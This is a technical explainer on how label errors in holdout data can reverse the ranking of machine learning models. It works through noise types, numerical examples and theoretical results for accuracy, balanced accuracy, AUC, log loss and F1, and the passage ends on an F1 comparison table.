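# Label noise in validation data and how it can reverse the ranking of machine learning models

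## What a holdout score measures when some labels are wrong

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Developers who build one by machine learning usually train several models, then keep the one that agrees most often with the labels on examples they have put aside for the comparison. Those labels come from people, sensors or other software, and they include some errors, which researchers call label noise.

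Most research on label noise deals with its effect on training. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, found considerably fewer works on testing models against wrong labels than on training with them. Errors in validation labels can cause a worse model to rank above a better one.

### Training, validation and test data

Each example in supervised learning pairs an input with a label, which names the input's category. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reproduce the training set's labels as closely as it can. How well a model does on the training set is a poor guide to how well it will do on other data. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* point out that a sloping line can never fit the training data worse than a flat one, even if the data are random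 noise. The flat line is one of the possible sloping lines, so extra flexibility always looks like an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks with enough parameters can fit a training set perfectly even when its labels are random, and that they then perform very poorly on other examples. This result helped inspire *Have we been Naive to Select Machine Learning Models?* (Farias, Ludermir and Bastos-Filho, 2022), whose worked example appears below. The general name for this failure is overfitting, in which a model learns errors or accidents of its data at the expense of the true pattern.

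To detect overfitting, developers keep some labelled examples out of training and score the model on those. These examples form a holdout set, and the score on them estimates how the model will do on future examples from the same source. A holdout set that developers use to choose among models, or to decide when to stop training one, is a validation set. Choosing the highest of many scores favours models that happened to do well on those particular examples, so careful developers keep a further set, the test set, and use it only at the end, to measure the winner. (Usage varies, and some writers swap the two names.)

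The usual way to select a model is to compute each candidate's accuracy on the validation set and choose the most accurate one. Public benchmarks, in which many research groups compete on the same data, work in much the same way. "Anything goes on the training set", as Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and the models are then ranked on the test set.

For this purpose, the order of the models matters more than their scores. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on Hardt's book, accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings do to a surprising degree. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching the size of the image dataset ImageNet but making it as different as they could in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs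 on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A holdout set on which every score is three points too low is therefore still useful for comparing models, provided the scores stay in the right order.

### Noisy accuracy and true accuracy

Su compares testing with wrong labels to grading a multiple-choice quiz from answer keys that teaching assistants wrote in poor handwriting. Where the key is wrong, a student who gives the right answer loses the mark, and a student who gives the same wrong answer as the key gains it. Noisy accuracy is the share of examples on which a model's prediction matches the recorded label, and true accuracy is the share on which it matches the correct label. A developer who has only the recorded labels can compute only noisy accuracy.

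A classifier's true accuracy can differ greatly from its noisy accuracy, which is measured against the recorded labels. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the example of eight images that a program has collected from the web under the label "chihuahua". Four show chihuahuas and four show muffins that look very similar to them. A classifier that tells them apart perfectly has a true accuracy of 100% and a noisy accuracy of 50%. To reach a noisy accuracy of 100%, a classifier would have to label every muffin a chihuahua.

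### Where wrong labels come from

Su writes that labels can be wrong because people get tired, lack expertise or stop paying attention, because something blocks a sensor's view, or because laboratory tests are inconclusive. In *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, Frénay and Kabán (2014) add cases in which the category is partly a matter of judgement. For example, two experts marking where a pattern begins and ends in an electrocardiogram often disagree slightly.

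Labels can easily be less accurate than the models they are used to evaluate. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite error rates of 3% to 7% for people explicitly asked to classify email. On a carefully labelled collection, a good spam filter of the time had an error rate below 0.5%.

The effect of label noise on a holdout score depends on the noise rate, which is how often the labels are wrong, and on which examples are mislabeled. Researchers classify label noise by the second factor.

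**Symmetric noise** gives every example the same probability of being mislabeled, and a mislabeled example is equally likely to receive any of the wrong classes. A clerk who occasionally hits a random key while entering category codes produces roughly this kind of noise. Frénay and Kabán report an estimate of about 5% for encoding errors in real databases, though some of those errors may not be symmetric. Researchers describe this process with a noise transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true class is recorded as each class. For ten classes and a noise rate of 20%, the diagonal entries are 0.8 and all others are 0.2/9, or about 0.022.

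**Class-conditional noise** depends only on an example's true class. An everyday source is the "report spam" button in an email program. Cormack and Kołcz note that systems which learn from the button assume any unreported message is legitimate. A user who deletes a spam message without reporting it therefore labels it legitimate, whereas marking a legitimate message as spam takes a deliberate click. The rows of the transition matrix then differ. In pair noise, a version common in laboratory experiments, examples from each affected class are mislabelled mainly as one related class. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes pair noise as harder to deal with than symmetric noise because its wrong labels are visually plausible.

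**Instance-dependent noise** varies with the features of each example. A radiologist is more likely to misread a blurred scan than a sharp one, even if both patients have the same disease, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard case. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes the probability of each recorded label as depending on the input as well as the true class. Two examples of the same class can therefore have different chances of being mislabeled, which a single transition matrix cannot represent.

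In 2014 Frénay and Kabán thought it unclear which kind of label noise was most realistic. According to *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, instance-dependent noise is closer to real annotation mistakes than class-conditional noise is. Real sources probably mix these kinds. For example, noise from the spam button is only approximately class-conditional, since users presumably overlook more of the spam that resembles ordinary mail.

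Noise of any of these kinds may or may not be class-preserving, which means that for every input, the most probable recorded label is still the most probable true label. Toner and Storkey give the example of animal photographs in which some wolves are labeled "dog". If annotators call a wolf a dog more often than they call it a wolf, the noise is not class-preserving. Symmetric noise fails this condition only when it is extreme. With ten classes, it remains class-preserving at any noise rate below 90%.

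Labels that fail the condition can still carry information about the true class. Suppose annotators label 60% of wolves as dogs and 10% of dogs as wolves. The most probable label for a wolf is wrong, but a wolf is still four times as likely as a dog to be labeled "wolf" (40% versus 10%). For two classes, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* therefore uses a weaker requirement, that the two error probabilities sum to less than one, which this example meets with a sum of 0.7.

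All of this assumes that the true class is among the available labels. Toner and Storkey also give the example of a picture of the golfer Tiger Woods labelled "tiger" in an animal dataset, where none of the labels is correct. Errors of this kind, called open-set noise, need separate treatment.

### One hundred examples, twenty of them wrong

Farias and colleagues use a small hypothetical example to show how wrong labels mislead model selection. A holdout set has 100 examples, 80 labeled correctly and 20 incorrectly. They compare two models on it twice, with different counts each time. In the table, the "robust" model in each pair has learned the true pattern, and the other is "overfitted". The last column assumes a task with two classes, so a prediction that differs from a wrong label must be correct.

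| Pair | Model | Matches among the 80 correct labels | Matches among the 20 wrong labels | Noisy accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied scores | Robust | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Tied scores | Overfitted | 60 | 20 | 80% | 60% |
| Overfitted model ahead | Robust | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Overfitted model ahead | Overfitted | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |

When the scores tie, a developer relying on the holdout set has no reason to prefer a model that is always right to one that is wrong on 40 of 100 examples. If the overfitted model had matched 61 of the correct labels instead of 60, it would have scored 81 to the other model's 80 and ranked first, despite a true accuracy of 61%.

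When the overfitted model is ahead, the ranking is reversed, because that model scores higher on the recorded labels although the robust model has the higher true accuracy. The overfitted model gets a perfect score, while the robust model loses 20 points for being right where the labels are wrong. Farias and colleagues expect the overfitted model to get only about 80% of the correctly labelled examples right in fresh data, and the robust model to get nearly all of them right. This is a prediction about models of this kind, and the counts alone do not establish it, since the overfitted model matched all 80 correct labels in the holdout set.

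### When the order reverses

The arithmetic generalises easily. Take a task with two classes and let r be the noise rate of the holdout set. For a given model, let a be its accuracy on the correctly labelled examples, and let w be the rate at which it reproduces the wrong labels. It agrees with the recorded label on a share a of the first group, which makes up 1 − r of the set, and on a share w of the rest:

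noisy accuracy = (1 − r)a + rw

On the wrongly labelled examples the model is right whenever it disagrees with the label, which happens at the rate 1 − w:

true accuracy = (1 − r)a + r(1 − w)

Subtracting the model's true accuracy from its holdout score gives r(2w − 1). The score therefore overstates true accuracy when the model reproduces more than half of the wrong labels, and understates it when the model reproduces fewer than half.

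To compare two models, define

D = (1 − r)(a_robust − a_overfitted)

E = r(w_overfitted − w_robust)

D is the robust model's advantage on the correctly labelled examples, as a share of the whole set. E is the extra share of the set on which the overfitted model reproduces a wrong label. Subtracting the overfitted model's accuracies from the robust model's gives

robust model's true lead = D + E

robust model's noisy lead = D − E

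E enters the two lines with opposite signs because each additional wrong label that the overfitted model reproduces is a mistake that the holdout score counts as correct. When E is positive, the ranking reverses if D + E is above zero and D − E is below zero, which happens exactly when |D| < E. If E is zero, both leads equal D and the ranking does not change. If E is negative, the model called "robust" reproduces more of the wrong labels, and the same rule applies with the models' names swapped.

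In the pair with tied scores, D = 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2 and E = 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. The true lead is 40 points and the noisy lead is zero, so any further drop in the noisy lead would reverse the ranking. In the pair with the overfitted model ahead, both models match every correct label, so D = 0, while E is again 0.2. The robust model leads by 20 points on the true labels but trails by 20 on the recorded ones. Both results agree with the table.

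D can also be negative in a reversal. A model may do slightly worse than its rival on the correctly labelled examples and still be better overall, because it is right on many of the mislabelled examples.

A developer who does not know which labels are wrong can measure D − E, but not D or E separately. However, E cannot exceed the noise rate r, because w lies between 0 and 1, so no reversal is possible once the noisy gap between two models is larger than 2r. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated an average of 3.3% wrong labels across ten widely used test sets. At that rate, a gap of more than 6.6 points rules out a reversal on the examples in the set, whichever labels are wrong, but candidates in a model selection are often much closer than that.

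With more than two classes, 1 − w is no longer a model's accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples, because a model that rejects a wrong label may choose a third class that is also wrong. If u is that accuracy, the only general constraint is u + w ≤ 1. True accuracy becomes (1 − r)a + ru, and the robust model's true lead becomes D + U, where U = r(u_robust − u_overfitted). The noisy lead is still D − E, so the order reverses only if D lies between −U and E. The limit of 2r still holds because U + E cannot exceed 2r.

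This limits what we can conclude from the case of Farias and colleagues. A model that reproduces a wrong label is certainly wrong, so we can calculate the overfitted models' true accuracy from their counts. It is 60% where the overfitted model ties with the robust one, and 80% where it scores 100. With three or more classes, the robust model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on its answers to the 20 wrongly labelled examples. Where the scores tie, the robust model is therefore better by at least 20 points. Where the overfitted model scores 100, the two could be equally accurate, if the robust model chose a class that was neither the label nor the correct answer all 20 times. The overfitted model's score would still be 20 points too high, but the ranking would not strictly be reversed.

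### How a model can match errors it never saw

The overfitted model in the example reproduces all 20 wrong labels in the holdout set. Memorising the training set cannot by itself produce these matches, because no model saw the holdout examples in training.

Suppose first that the label errors are independent of the input, like the clerk's slips, and that the model's mistakes are independent of those errors. A two-class model with a true accuracy of 80% then matches a wrong label only when it is mistaken, so it has a 0.2 probability of matching each one and matches 4 of the 20 on average. If its mistakes are also independent of one another, the probability that it matches all 20 is 0.2^20, or about one in 95 trillion. Trying many models hardly helps. Farias and colleagues trained 5,600 small networks in each run of their experiment, and even 5,600 independent attempts would raise the probability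 to only about 6 in 100 billion.

Under the same assumption, the expected noisy accuracy of this model is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, compared with 80% for a model that is always right. The ranking is correct, but the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, based their early analysis on this kind of independence between the labeller and the classifier. When it does not hold, they could derive only upper and lower bounds on the true error rate.

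Luck thus cannot plausibly explain a 20-point reversal, though it can explain a reversal of a point or less, where a few coincidences can decide which model ranks higher.

Larger reversals require label errors that fall unevenly on the models' mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz show that this can happen even between two very good spam filters, using labels with an error rate of 6%. A filter with a true error rate of 0.5% may then show an apparent rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, and a filter with a true rate of 1.0% anywhere from 5.0% to 7.0%. The apparent rate is lowest when all of the filter's mistakes fall on wrongly labelled messages, so that each mistake counts as a success, and highest when none of them do. If the better filter shows an apparent rate of 6.5% and the worse one 5.0%, the better filter truly leads by half a point but appears to trail by one and a half. In the terms above, D is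 −0.5 points and E is 1 point.

Instance-dependent noise makes a model's errors likely to overlap with the annotator's. For example, an annotator and a mediocre model may both label a blurred photograph of a wolf as a dog. This can happen even if the model has not learned anyone's errors, because the same pictures are hard for both to classify. The mediocre model's wrong answer is then scored as correct, while a better model that correctly answers "wolf" is marked wrong.

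The errors may instead follow a pattern that the model could learn. Developers commonly split one labelled collection into training and holdout sets, so the same labelling habits cause errors in both. For example, some email users may report newsletters as spam even though they once signed up for them. A filter trained on their reports can learn that newsletters are spam, and it will then match the same error on holdout messages. The calculation with 0.2^20 no longer applies, because one learned rule produces all 20 matches and they are not separate coincidences.

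Toner and Storkey prove that the model with the highest noisy accuracy also has the highest true accuracy if every candidate is uncorrelated with the noise. Their result applies to class-preserving noise whose rate can vary from example to example but which makes every wrong class equally likely. They add that trained classifiers may well not meet the condition, since they learned from data with the same noise. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) states that models often learn meaningful patterns early in training and later overfit the wrong labels. If those labels contain a pattern that recurs in the holdout set, the later version of a model can gain holdout accuracy by reproducing that pattern, even though the model has become worse.

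## Which kinds of label error preserve the ranking

In a finite holdout set, chance alone can put the wrong model first. In an unlimited holdout set, every rate equals its expected value, so only label errors can distort the ranking. Accuracy measured against noisy labels can still rank models wrongly in that case, depending on how the label errors are distributed across classes and inputs and on which mistakes the models make.

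### Symmetric noise

Symmetric noise keeps the ranking intact unless the noise is extreme. Let c be the number of classes, r the noise rate, and e a model's true error, which is one minus its true accuracy. When the model predicts the true class, it agrees with the recorded label with probability 1 − r. When it predicts a wrong class, it agrees only if the recorded label is the same wrong class, which under symmetric noise has probability r/(c − 1). Together,

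noisy accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − r) + e × r/(c − 1)

Subtracting both sides from one gives

noisy error = e × (1 − cr/(c − 1)) + r

The multiplier of e and the added r are the same for every model, so a model with a lower true error also has a lower noisy error as long as the multiplier is positive. With ten classes and 20% noise, for example, the multiplier is 7/9, or about 0.78. Models with true errors of 5% and 10% then have noisy errors of 23.9% and 27.8%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.9, but the better model still ranks first.

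The multiplier reaches zero when r equals (c − 1)/c, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At that rate, the recorded label is equally likely to be any class, whatever the true class, so all models get the same score. At higher rates, the ranking reverses. For example, with two classes and 60% noise, a perfect model matches 40% of the labels, while a model that is always wrong matches 60%.

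Toner and Storkey prove the formula for any number of classes. When they trained a neural network on handwritten digits with 36% symmetric noise, the two accuracies stayed very close to the predicted line. The two-class version of the formula is standard in learning theory and goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988). Diochnos (2026) uses it in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* to explain why a learner can still look for the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, even though some labels are wrong.

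### Mistakes that cost less than others

Other kinds of noise can make some mistakes cheaper than others. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive an equation that shows this for all class-conditional noise. Write T(i, j) for the probability that an example of true class i carries the recorded label j. On an example of class i, a correct prediction agrees with the label with probability T(i, i), and a prediction of class j agrees with probability T(i, j). Predicting j by mistake therefore lowers the expected score by the difference between the two:

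noisy accuracy = (1 − r) − the sum of m(i, j) × [T(i, i) − T(i, j)]

Here m(i, j) is the share of all examples that belong to class i but are assigned to class j by the model, and the sum runs over every pair of different classes. A perfect model scores 1 − r, because its predictions differ from every wrong label.

True accuracy subtracts each mistake at full weight, while noisy accuracy weights it by T(i, i) − T(i, j). Under symmetric noise every mistake has the same weight, 1 − cr/(c − 1), so the order of the models does not change. When the weights differ, a model that makes many low-weight mistakes can score higher than one that makes a few high-weight mistakes.

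In this example, two classes are the same size, and annotators label 40% of class 1 as class 0 but never mislabel class 0. The "report spam" button produces roughly this kind of error. The table compares two models by their hit rates, the share of each true class that they classify correctly.

| | Robust model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on class 1 | 95% | 60% |
| Hit rate on class 0 | 80% | 95% |
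| True accuracy | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Noisy accuracy | 69.5% | 73.5% |

The robust model leads by 10 points on the true labels but trails by 4 on the recorded ones. It agrees with the recorded label in 59% of class 1 cases (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4) and 80% of class 0 cases, an average of 69.5%. The other model agrees in 52% of class 1 cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and 95% of class 0 cases, an average of 73.5%.

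The ranking reverses because the noisy labels hide most of the effect of mistakes on class 1. Each mistake on class 1 lowers the expected number of matches with the labels by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while each mistake on class 0 lowers it by 1. The other model is wrong on 22.5% of all examples, but 20 of those 22.5 points are mistakes on class 1, so it loses only 6.5 points of measured accuracy. The robust model is wrong on 12.5% of examples, mostly in class 0, and loses 10.5 points. This can happen even if neither model was trained on wrong labels, because a model that underpredicts class 1 benefits when annotators also underuse that label.

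With more than two classes, different mistakes on the same class can lower noisy accuracy by different amounts. Toner and Storkey give an example in which the recorded label is the true class 60% of the time, a second class 35% of the time and a third class 5% of the time. Two models each predict the true class on 60% of examples. If one always errs towards the second class, its noisy accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 50%. If the other always errs towards the third, its noisy accuracy is 38%. Even a model that predicts the true class on 70% of examples would score only 43.5% if all its mistakes went to the third class, 6.5 points below the first model.

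### What Chen and colleagues prove

Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a noisy validation set is reliable. Their main theorem has three assumptions:

- The noise is class-conditional.
- Each class keeps its own label more often than it receives any other single label, a condition called diagonal dominance.
- The candidates include a perfect classifier, one with a true accuracy of 100%.

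The theorem then states that the perfect classifier has the highest noisy accuracy, 1 − r, and that a model whose noisy accuracy approaches this maximum also approaches 100% true accuracy. Under diagonal dominance, every mistake lowers noisy accuracy, so only a model without mistakes reaches the maximum.

The example with two classes fits the first two assumptions. A perfect model would score 80% and beat both of the others, as the theorem implies. But the theorem does not determine how two imperfect models rank, and developers rarely have a perfect model among their candidates.

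Chen and colleagues also show that a model's true error is at most its shortfall from the ceiling divided by the smallest expected loss of measured accuracy per mistake, which is 0.2 in the example. The robust model falls 10.5 points short of the 80% ceiling, so its true error is at most 52.5%. The other model falls 6.5 points short, so its true error is at most 32.5%. Both bounds are correct, since the true errors are 12.5% and 22.5% respectively, but the worse model gets the smaller bound.

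The bound becomes useful near the ceiling. A model within one point of the 80% ceiling would have a true error of at most 5%. The true error is also at least the shortfall divided by the largest drop in measured accuracy per unit of true error, which is 1 here. The order of two models is therefore certain when one's shortfall is more than five times the other's. To apply this rule, a developer has to know the transition matrix, or at least have good limits on it.

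Two further theorems concern finite samples. The first shows that a model which fits enough noisy training examples as well as possible will be close to perfect. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with eight possible inputs, two classes and 25% symmetric noise. With eight training examples, a model can fit every label, including the wrong ones, so its true accuracy is 75%. With 32 examples, several share each input and their labels conflict, so the best-fitting model predicts the majority label and is right on every input. An unlimited noisy holdout set would rank these two models correctly, with scores of 62.5% and 75%. The second theorem limits how much chance can inflate a measured score. With 1,000 validation examples, the score exceeds its expected value by more than 4.8 points at most 1% of the time. This limit applies only to the difference between measured and expected noisy accuracy,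 so it does not help when the expected score is higher for the worse model.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the input determines the true class. Many real inputs are ambiguous, and for these, diagonal dominance is not enough to preserve the ranking. Suppose that 70% of the messages with a certain wording are spam, and that users fail to report 40% of spam. Only 42% of these messages are then labelled "spam", so a filter gets a higher noisy accuracy by letting them through. Blocking them would give the higher noisy accuracy only if more than 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, of them were spam. The noise is therefore not class-preserving, in Toner and Storkey's terms, for inputs whose true probability of being spam is between 50% and 83%.

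### Five results on choosing by noisy accuracy

Toner and Storkey summarise their theory in five facts, which cover a wider range of noise. In the table, "uniform" means class-conditional.

| Fact | Noise | Condition on the candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform, symmetric and class-preserving | None | Noisy and true accuracy give the same order |
| 2 | Any other | None | For some data and some candidates, noisy accuracy selects a worse model |
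| 3 | Any class-preserving noise | One candidate is the best possible classifier | That candidate has the highest noisy accuracy |
| 4 | Symmetric and class-preserving, with a rate that varies between inputs | Their accuracy is uncorrelated with the noise rate | Noisy accuracy selects the best candidate |
| 5 | Uniform, asymmetric and class-preserving | None | The loss from choosing by noisy accuracy has an upper limit |

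Fact 3 resembles Chen and colleagues' theorem, but it also allows ambiguous inputs and noise that depends on the input. Its condition is just as demanding. Toner and Storkey say that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the best possible classifier.

Fact 2 is compatible with the claim that a noisy validation set is reliable, because the two results concern different questions. Chen and colleagues ask whether a perfect model comes first, while Fact 2 concerns whether the best candidate comes first in every possible set of candidates, including sets in which all of them are flawed.

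To prove Fact 2, Toner and Storkey consider data with a single input, for which a model's prediction is a choice of class. Noisy accuracy is then safe only if the classes have the same order of probability among the recorded labels as among the true labels. If the true class is certain, the other classes all have probability zero, so they must also be equally likely among the recorded labels. The wrong labels for each class must therefore be spread evenly over the other classes. If all classes are equally likely, the recorded labels must be too, so every class must have the same noise rate. Toner and Storkey then compare different inputs to show that the rate must also be the same for every input.

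This worst-case result shows that every other kind of noise can mislead a developer who has the wrong set of candidate models, but it does not show how often that happens.

Fact 5 limits the damage when prices differ. The quantity in question is selection regret, the true accuracy lost by taking the selected model instead of the best candidate. Toner and Storkey assume that each input has one certain true class and that every class has the same set of error probabilities, though these may point to different classes. Let t_max and t_min be the highest and lowest probabilities of any particular wrong label. Then

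selection regret ≤ (noisy error of the selected model − r) × [1/(1 − r − t_max) − 1/(1 − r − t_min)]

The denominators are the smallest and largest amounts by which a mistake can lower a model's chance of matching the noisy label. When the two are equal, the noise is symmetric and the regret is zero. Toner and Storkey calculate the limit on regret for three classes with 50% noise, where the two wrong labels have probabilities of 20% and 30%. If the selected model has a noisy accuracy of 40%, it could be up to 16.7 percentage points worse than the best candidate. The limit is higher for pair noise, where t_min is zero. At a noise rate of 40% and a noisy accuracy of 50%, it is 33.3 points.

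Toner and Storkey found a loss of about this size in an experiment. They generated 2,000 examples in three classes, with 20 features, ten of them informative. They changed about 42% of the labels (41% according to their appendix) to the next class in a cycle, then trained decision trees of different depths on these data. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the number of questions in a row. The depth with the highest accuracy on the noisy validation labels had a true accuracy 18 percentage points below that of the best depth.

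At 42% noise, mistaking a class for the next one in the cycle lowers expected noisy accuracy on that example by 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, while mistaking it for the remaining class lowers it by 0.58. Trees that learn from such labels are likely to make the first mistake often. Chance may account for part of the 18 points, because the dataset is small and such heavy noise leaves only small differences in score. The type of model also matters, since a neural network trained on the same data lost very little when its stopping point was chosen by noisy accuracy.

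### Noise that varies between inputs

When the noise rate depends on the input, a ranking can reverse even if no class is favoured over another. Toner and Storkey extend the formula for symmetric noise to this case by adding one term:

noisy error = e × (1 − cr/(c − 1)) + r + [c/(c − 1)] × covariance

Here r is the average noise rate, and the covariance is between a model's probability of being right on an input and the noise rate there. A positive covariance raises the model's noisy error, and it occurs when the model is most accurate on the inputs with the noisiest labels. The covariance is negative when the model is accurate mainly on examples with reliable labels. If it is zero for every candidate, the original formula applies, which is how Toner and Storkey obtain Fact 4.

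For example, suppose half the photographs in a two-class collection are sharp and have no label errors, and the other half are blurred and have 40% symmetric noise. One model classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Another classifies all the sharp photographs and 70% of the blurred ones correctly. Their true accuracies are 90% and 85%. On the blurred photographs, the first model agrees with 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the labels and the second with 54%, so a 20-point advantage in true accuracy shrinks to 4 points. Over the whole collection, their noisy accuracies are 74% and 77%, so the worse model ranks first.

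The noise in this example is class-preserving, but blur alone can reverse the ranking, even if the models' mistakes don't resemble the annotators'. This is because noisy accuracy gives full weight to the easy photographs and a fifth of that to the hard ones.

### Balanced accuracy and AUC

Some scores, such as balanced accuracy, are less sensitive than accuracy to class-conditional noise. Balanced accuracy averages a classifier's hit rates on the two classes, so each class counts equally whatever its size. A developer with noisy labels can compute it by treating the recorded classes as the true ones.

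In the example where annotators miss 40% of class 1, balanced accuracy restores the correct order. Every example recorded as class 1 truly belongs to it, so the robust model's hit rate there is still 95%. The examples recorded as class 0 make up 70% of the set, with 50 points truly from class 0 and 20 from class 1. The robust model assigns 80% of the true class 0 examples and 5% of the mislabeled class 1 examples to class 0, which is 41 of the 70 points, or 58.6%. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 95% and 58.6%, or 76.8%, compared with 69.6% for the other model.

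Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that this always works for two classes and class-conditional noise, provided the two error probabilities sum to less than one. Let α be the share of wrong labels among the examples recorded as class 1, and β the share among those recorded as class 0. If h1 and h0 are a model's true hit rates, its hit rates on the recorded classes are

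recorded class 1: (1 − α)h1 + α(1 − h0)

recorded class 0: (1 − β)h0 + β(1 − h1)

In the average of the two lines, h1 and h0 have the same multiplier:

noisy balanced accuracy = (1 − α − β) × true balanced accuracy + (α + β)/2

All models therefore keep their order, so a developer can rank them without knowing α or β. In the example, α is 0 and β is 2/7, so true values of 87.5% and 77.5% become 76.8% and 69.6%.

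The result holds even for some noise that is not class-preserving, such as the earlier example, where annotators label 60% of wolves as dogs and 10% of dogs as wolves. With equal numbers of wolves and dogs, a program that always answers "dog" agrees with 75% of the labels, while a perfect classifier agrees with only 65%. Balanced accuracy on the same labels is 50% for the program and 70% for the perfect classifier.

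Menon and colleagues prove the same formula for AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For a model that gives each example a numerical score, AUC is the probability that a random example of class 1 scores higher than a random example of class 0, with ties counting as half. With noisy labels, some pairs contain two examples of the same true class, and these contribute one half on average for every model. Pairs in which both labels are wrong count in the opposite direction. The AUC measured on noisy labels is therefore the true AUC multiplied by 1 − α − β, plus (α + β)/2.

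Menon and colleagues trained small neural networks on corrupted labels without using the noise rates, then scored them on correct labels. Flipping 20% of positive and 40% of negative labels raised the balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy, from 3.6% to 4.1% on a set of handwritten digits and from 6.9% to 10.5% on a set of emails. The multiplier 1 − α − β still shrinks the differences between models, so telling them apart takes more examples.

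The guarantee covers only the order of true balanced accuracy, which matches the order of true accuracy in the example only because the classes are equally large. If class 0 made up 90% of the examples, the robust model would have 81.5% true accuracy and the other model 91.5%, but balanced accuracy would still be higher for the robust model. A developer who cares about overall accuracy but selects by balanced accuracy would then choose the wrong model, even with perfect labels.

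It also fails when the noise depends on the input. If the two classes are equally common and equally blurred in the collection of photographs, and each model does equally well on both, balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy and reverses the order in the same way. So does AUC, which equals balanced accuracy for models that output only a class. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a weaker result for AUC, that maximising it on noisy labels still leads to the best true AUC under a broad range of input-dependent noise. Like the theorem of Chen and colleagues, this result concerns finding the best possible model and does not settle the order of two imperfect ones.

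With three or more classes, some wrong answers can again match the noisy labels more often than others. Suppose three classes are equally common, and each example keeps its correct label 60% of the time, gets the label of the next class in a cycle 35% of the time, and gets the label of the remaining class 5% of the time. If a model makes the same kinds of mistakes on each class, its balanced accuracy on the noisy labels equals its ordinary accuracy on them. A model that is right 70% of the time can then still score lower than one that is right 60% of the time.

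Few other scores have this protection. Menon and colleagues prove that, among weighted sums of the two classes' error rates, only balanced error and its multiples stay linearly related to their true values under every corruption the paper considers. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) makes a similar distinction for training. A developer can minimise the ordinary error rate if they know the contamination rates and the share of each class, but can optimise balanced error or AUC without knowing the contamination rates.

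### Log loss

Many developers compare models by log loss, which also accounts for a model's confidence. The log loss on an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label, and a lower average is better. Even mild symmetric noise can reverse a ranking by log loss.

Suppose there are two classes and 10% symmetric noise. One classifier is always right and assigns its answers a probability of 0.99. Another is right 95% of the time and assigns its answers a probability of 0.8. The table also shows absolute error, which is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the label.

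| | Always right, confidence 0.99 | 95% right, confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on true labels | 0.010 | 0.292 |
| Log loss on noisy labels | 0.470 | 0.417 |
| Absolute error on true labels | 0.010 | 0.230 |
| Absolute error on noisy labels | 0.108 | 0.284 |

The perfect classifier has a worse log loss because a tenth of the examples have wrong labels. It assigns each wrong label a probability of 0.01, which gives a loss of 4.61, compared with 1.61 for a probability of 0.2. These examples account for 0.461 of its average log loss of 0.470.

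Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) show in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that a loss orders all models identically at every symmetric noise rate r below one half if and only if the sum of its values under the two possible labels is the same for every prediction. The expected noisy loss equals (1 − 2r) times the true loss plus r times this sum, so a constant sum adds the same amount to every model's score.

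For plain error, a prediction's losses under the two possible labels always sum to 1, because exactly one of the labels would make the prediction wrong. The sum is also 1 for absolute error, which keeps the classifiers in the right order. For log loss, the sum grows with confidence, from 1.39 at a probability of 0.5 to 1.83 at 0.8 and 4.62 at 0.99. Noisy labels therefore add a penalty for confidence, even when it is justified.

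Adjusting each model's confidence to the noisy labels before comparing the models removes the reversal in this example. The perfect classifier agrees with 90% of the labels, and at a confidence of 0.9 its log loss falls to 0.325. The other classifier agrees with 86%, and at a confidence of 0.86 its log loss is 0.405. However, the adjusted confidences reflect how often the models agree with the noisy labels, and underestimate how often the models are right.

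### F1

F1 is a common score for models that find rare items, such as spam in a mailbox where most messages are legitimate. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive, and recall, the share of positive items that the model flags. Symmetric noise can reverse a ranking by F1, as it can a ranking by log loss.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are spam. A cautious filter flags 60 messages, all of them spam. An eager filter flags 150, of which 90 are spam. Symmetric noise then flips 10% of the labels, so 180 messages are labeled "spam", of which 90 are spam and 90 are legitimate.

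| | Cautious filter, true labels | Cautious filter, noisy labels | Eager filter, true labels | Eager filter, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 86.8% | 93.0% | 84.4% |
| F1 | 75.0% | 45.0% | 72.0% | 52.7% |
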